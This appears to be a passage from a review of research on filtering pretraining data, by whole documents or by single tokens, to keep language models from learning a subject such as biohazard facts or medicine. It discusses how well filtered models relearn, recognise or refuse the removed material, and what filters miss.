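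The filtered models scored close to chance when the answer choices were hidden, though their general ability was almost unchanged. They scored well above the 25% expected from guessing when the choices were shown, so they either kept some relevant knowledge or used remaining clues in the answers. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 percentage points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

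The filtered models could still understand and reason about the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. The group wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This is strong evidence against blindness to the subject, since a model whose representation contained nothing about the passage couldn't have answered from it.

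The facts also seem to have been missing from the weights rather than hidden there. The filtered models continued to lack this knowledge through much more additional training on the subject than did models in which O'Brien and colleagues had tried to suppress it after pretraining. However, they didn't probe the representations, and they leave the internal mechanisms of this kind of ignorance to future research. Their questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out dangerous work.

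They propose that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but less well against general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. This would explain why other researchers found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes harder to make safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests both selectively filtering harmful content and adding context to discussions of AI systems that behave badly.

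The proposal fits the results on toxic text, but nobody has tested it by filtering facts and tendencies from the same collection with equally accurate filters. The experiments above used different models, data and measures.

### Removing single tokens

A document about another subject may contain a few sentences of the material that a developer wants to remove. Removing the whole document also discards useful text, but keeping it leaves those sentences in the training data, where even short fragments can affect what the model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

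They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version, called loss masking, medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared both versions with document filtering.

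The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as an unfiltered model in subjects far from medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical ability a filter removed by calculating how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, it would need about 30 times less than a model trained with document filtering and more than 7,000 times less than one trained with token removal.

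Token filtering made correct answers much rarer when the models answered common health questions in their own words. The paper gives the reduction as a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Some answers were fluent but false, and others repeated the same word. When a question contained medical words, the models could still write them but almost always used them wrongly.

A linear probe also separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. This rules out strict blindness to the label "medical", but it doesn't show that the models understood what medicine is, because the probe might rely on particular words or on a word being unfamiliar.

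Rathi and Radford favour an explanation based on unfamiliarity. In their tests, probes on the filtered models struggled to distinguish tokens in neurology papers from tokens in infectious disease papers. Like the encoder that gives every frowning face the same unusual output, these models can mark text as unfamiliar but have trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another.

A language model can learn which questions to refuse from their unfamiliarity alone. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

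| Filter | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary questions | Nearly as often as health questions |

Document filtering leaves medical words in documents on other subjects, which may blur the difference between familiar and unfamiliar words. A model doesn't need to know a subject's facts to learn to refuse questions about it. But if a developer removes several subjects from the training data and wants the model to treat them differently, the model may be unable to tell them apart.

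Filtering is also not the most effective way to make a subject hard to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining made it harder to restore than filtering alone did.

### Errors in the filter

How much of a subject remains in the training text depends on what the filter misses, which is hard to measure. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the relevant documents in two tests. The first test used scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the list came from similar papers. The second added web pages, but only ones the list had already flagged, so it couldn't reveal relevant pages the list had missed. The list may catch a smaller share of the relevant documents in ordinary web text.

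Filters also miss some text they are meant to catch and remove some that should be kept. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that the filters it examined did not flag. It also reports that annotators objected to removing practical health information and some political views.

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. When they deliberately flipped some of its decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more medical text but also removes more non-medical text, which made their models worse in general.

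The type of filter may affect what a model loses. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse filtering for censorship, argues that keyword filters more easily remove specific facts, while filters based on trained models can also remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. The paper does not measure this difference. The medical experiments don't support the claim for concepts as broad as medicine, because models still recognised medical text after a trained classifier had filtered their training data.

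Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion, so neither study can show whether the trend continues in much larger models.
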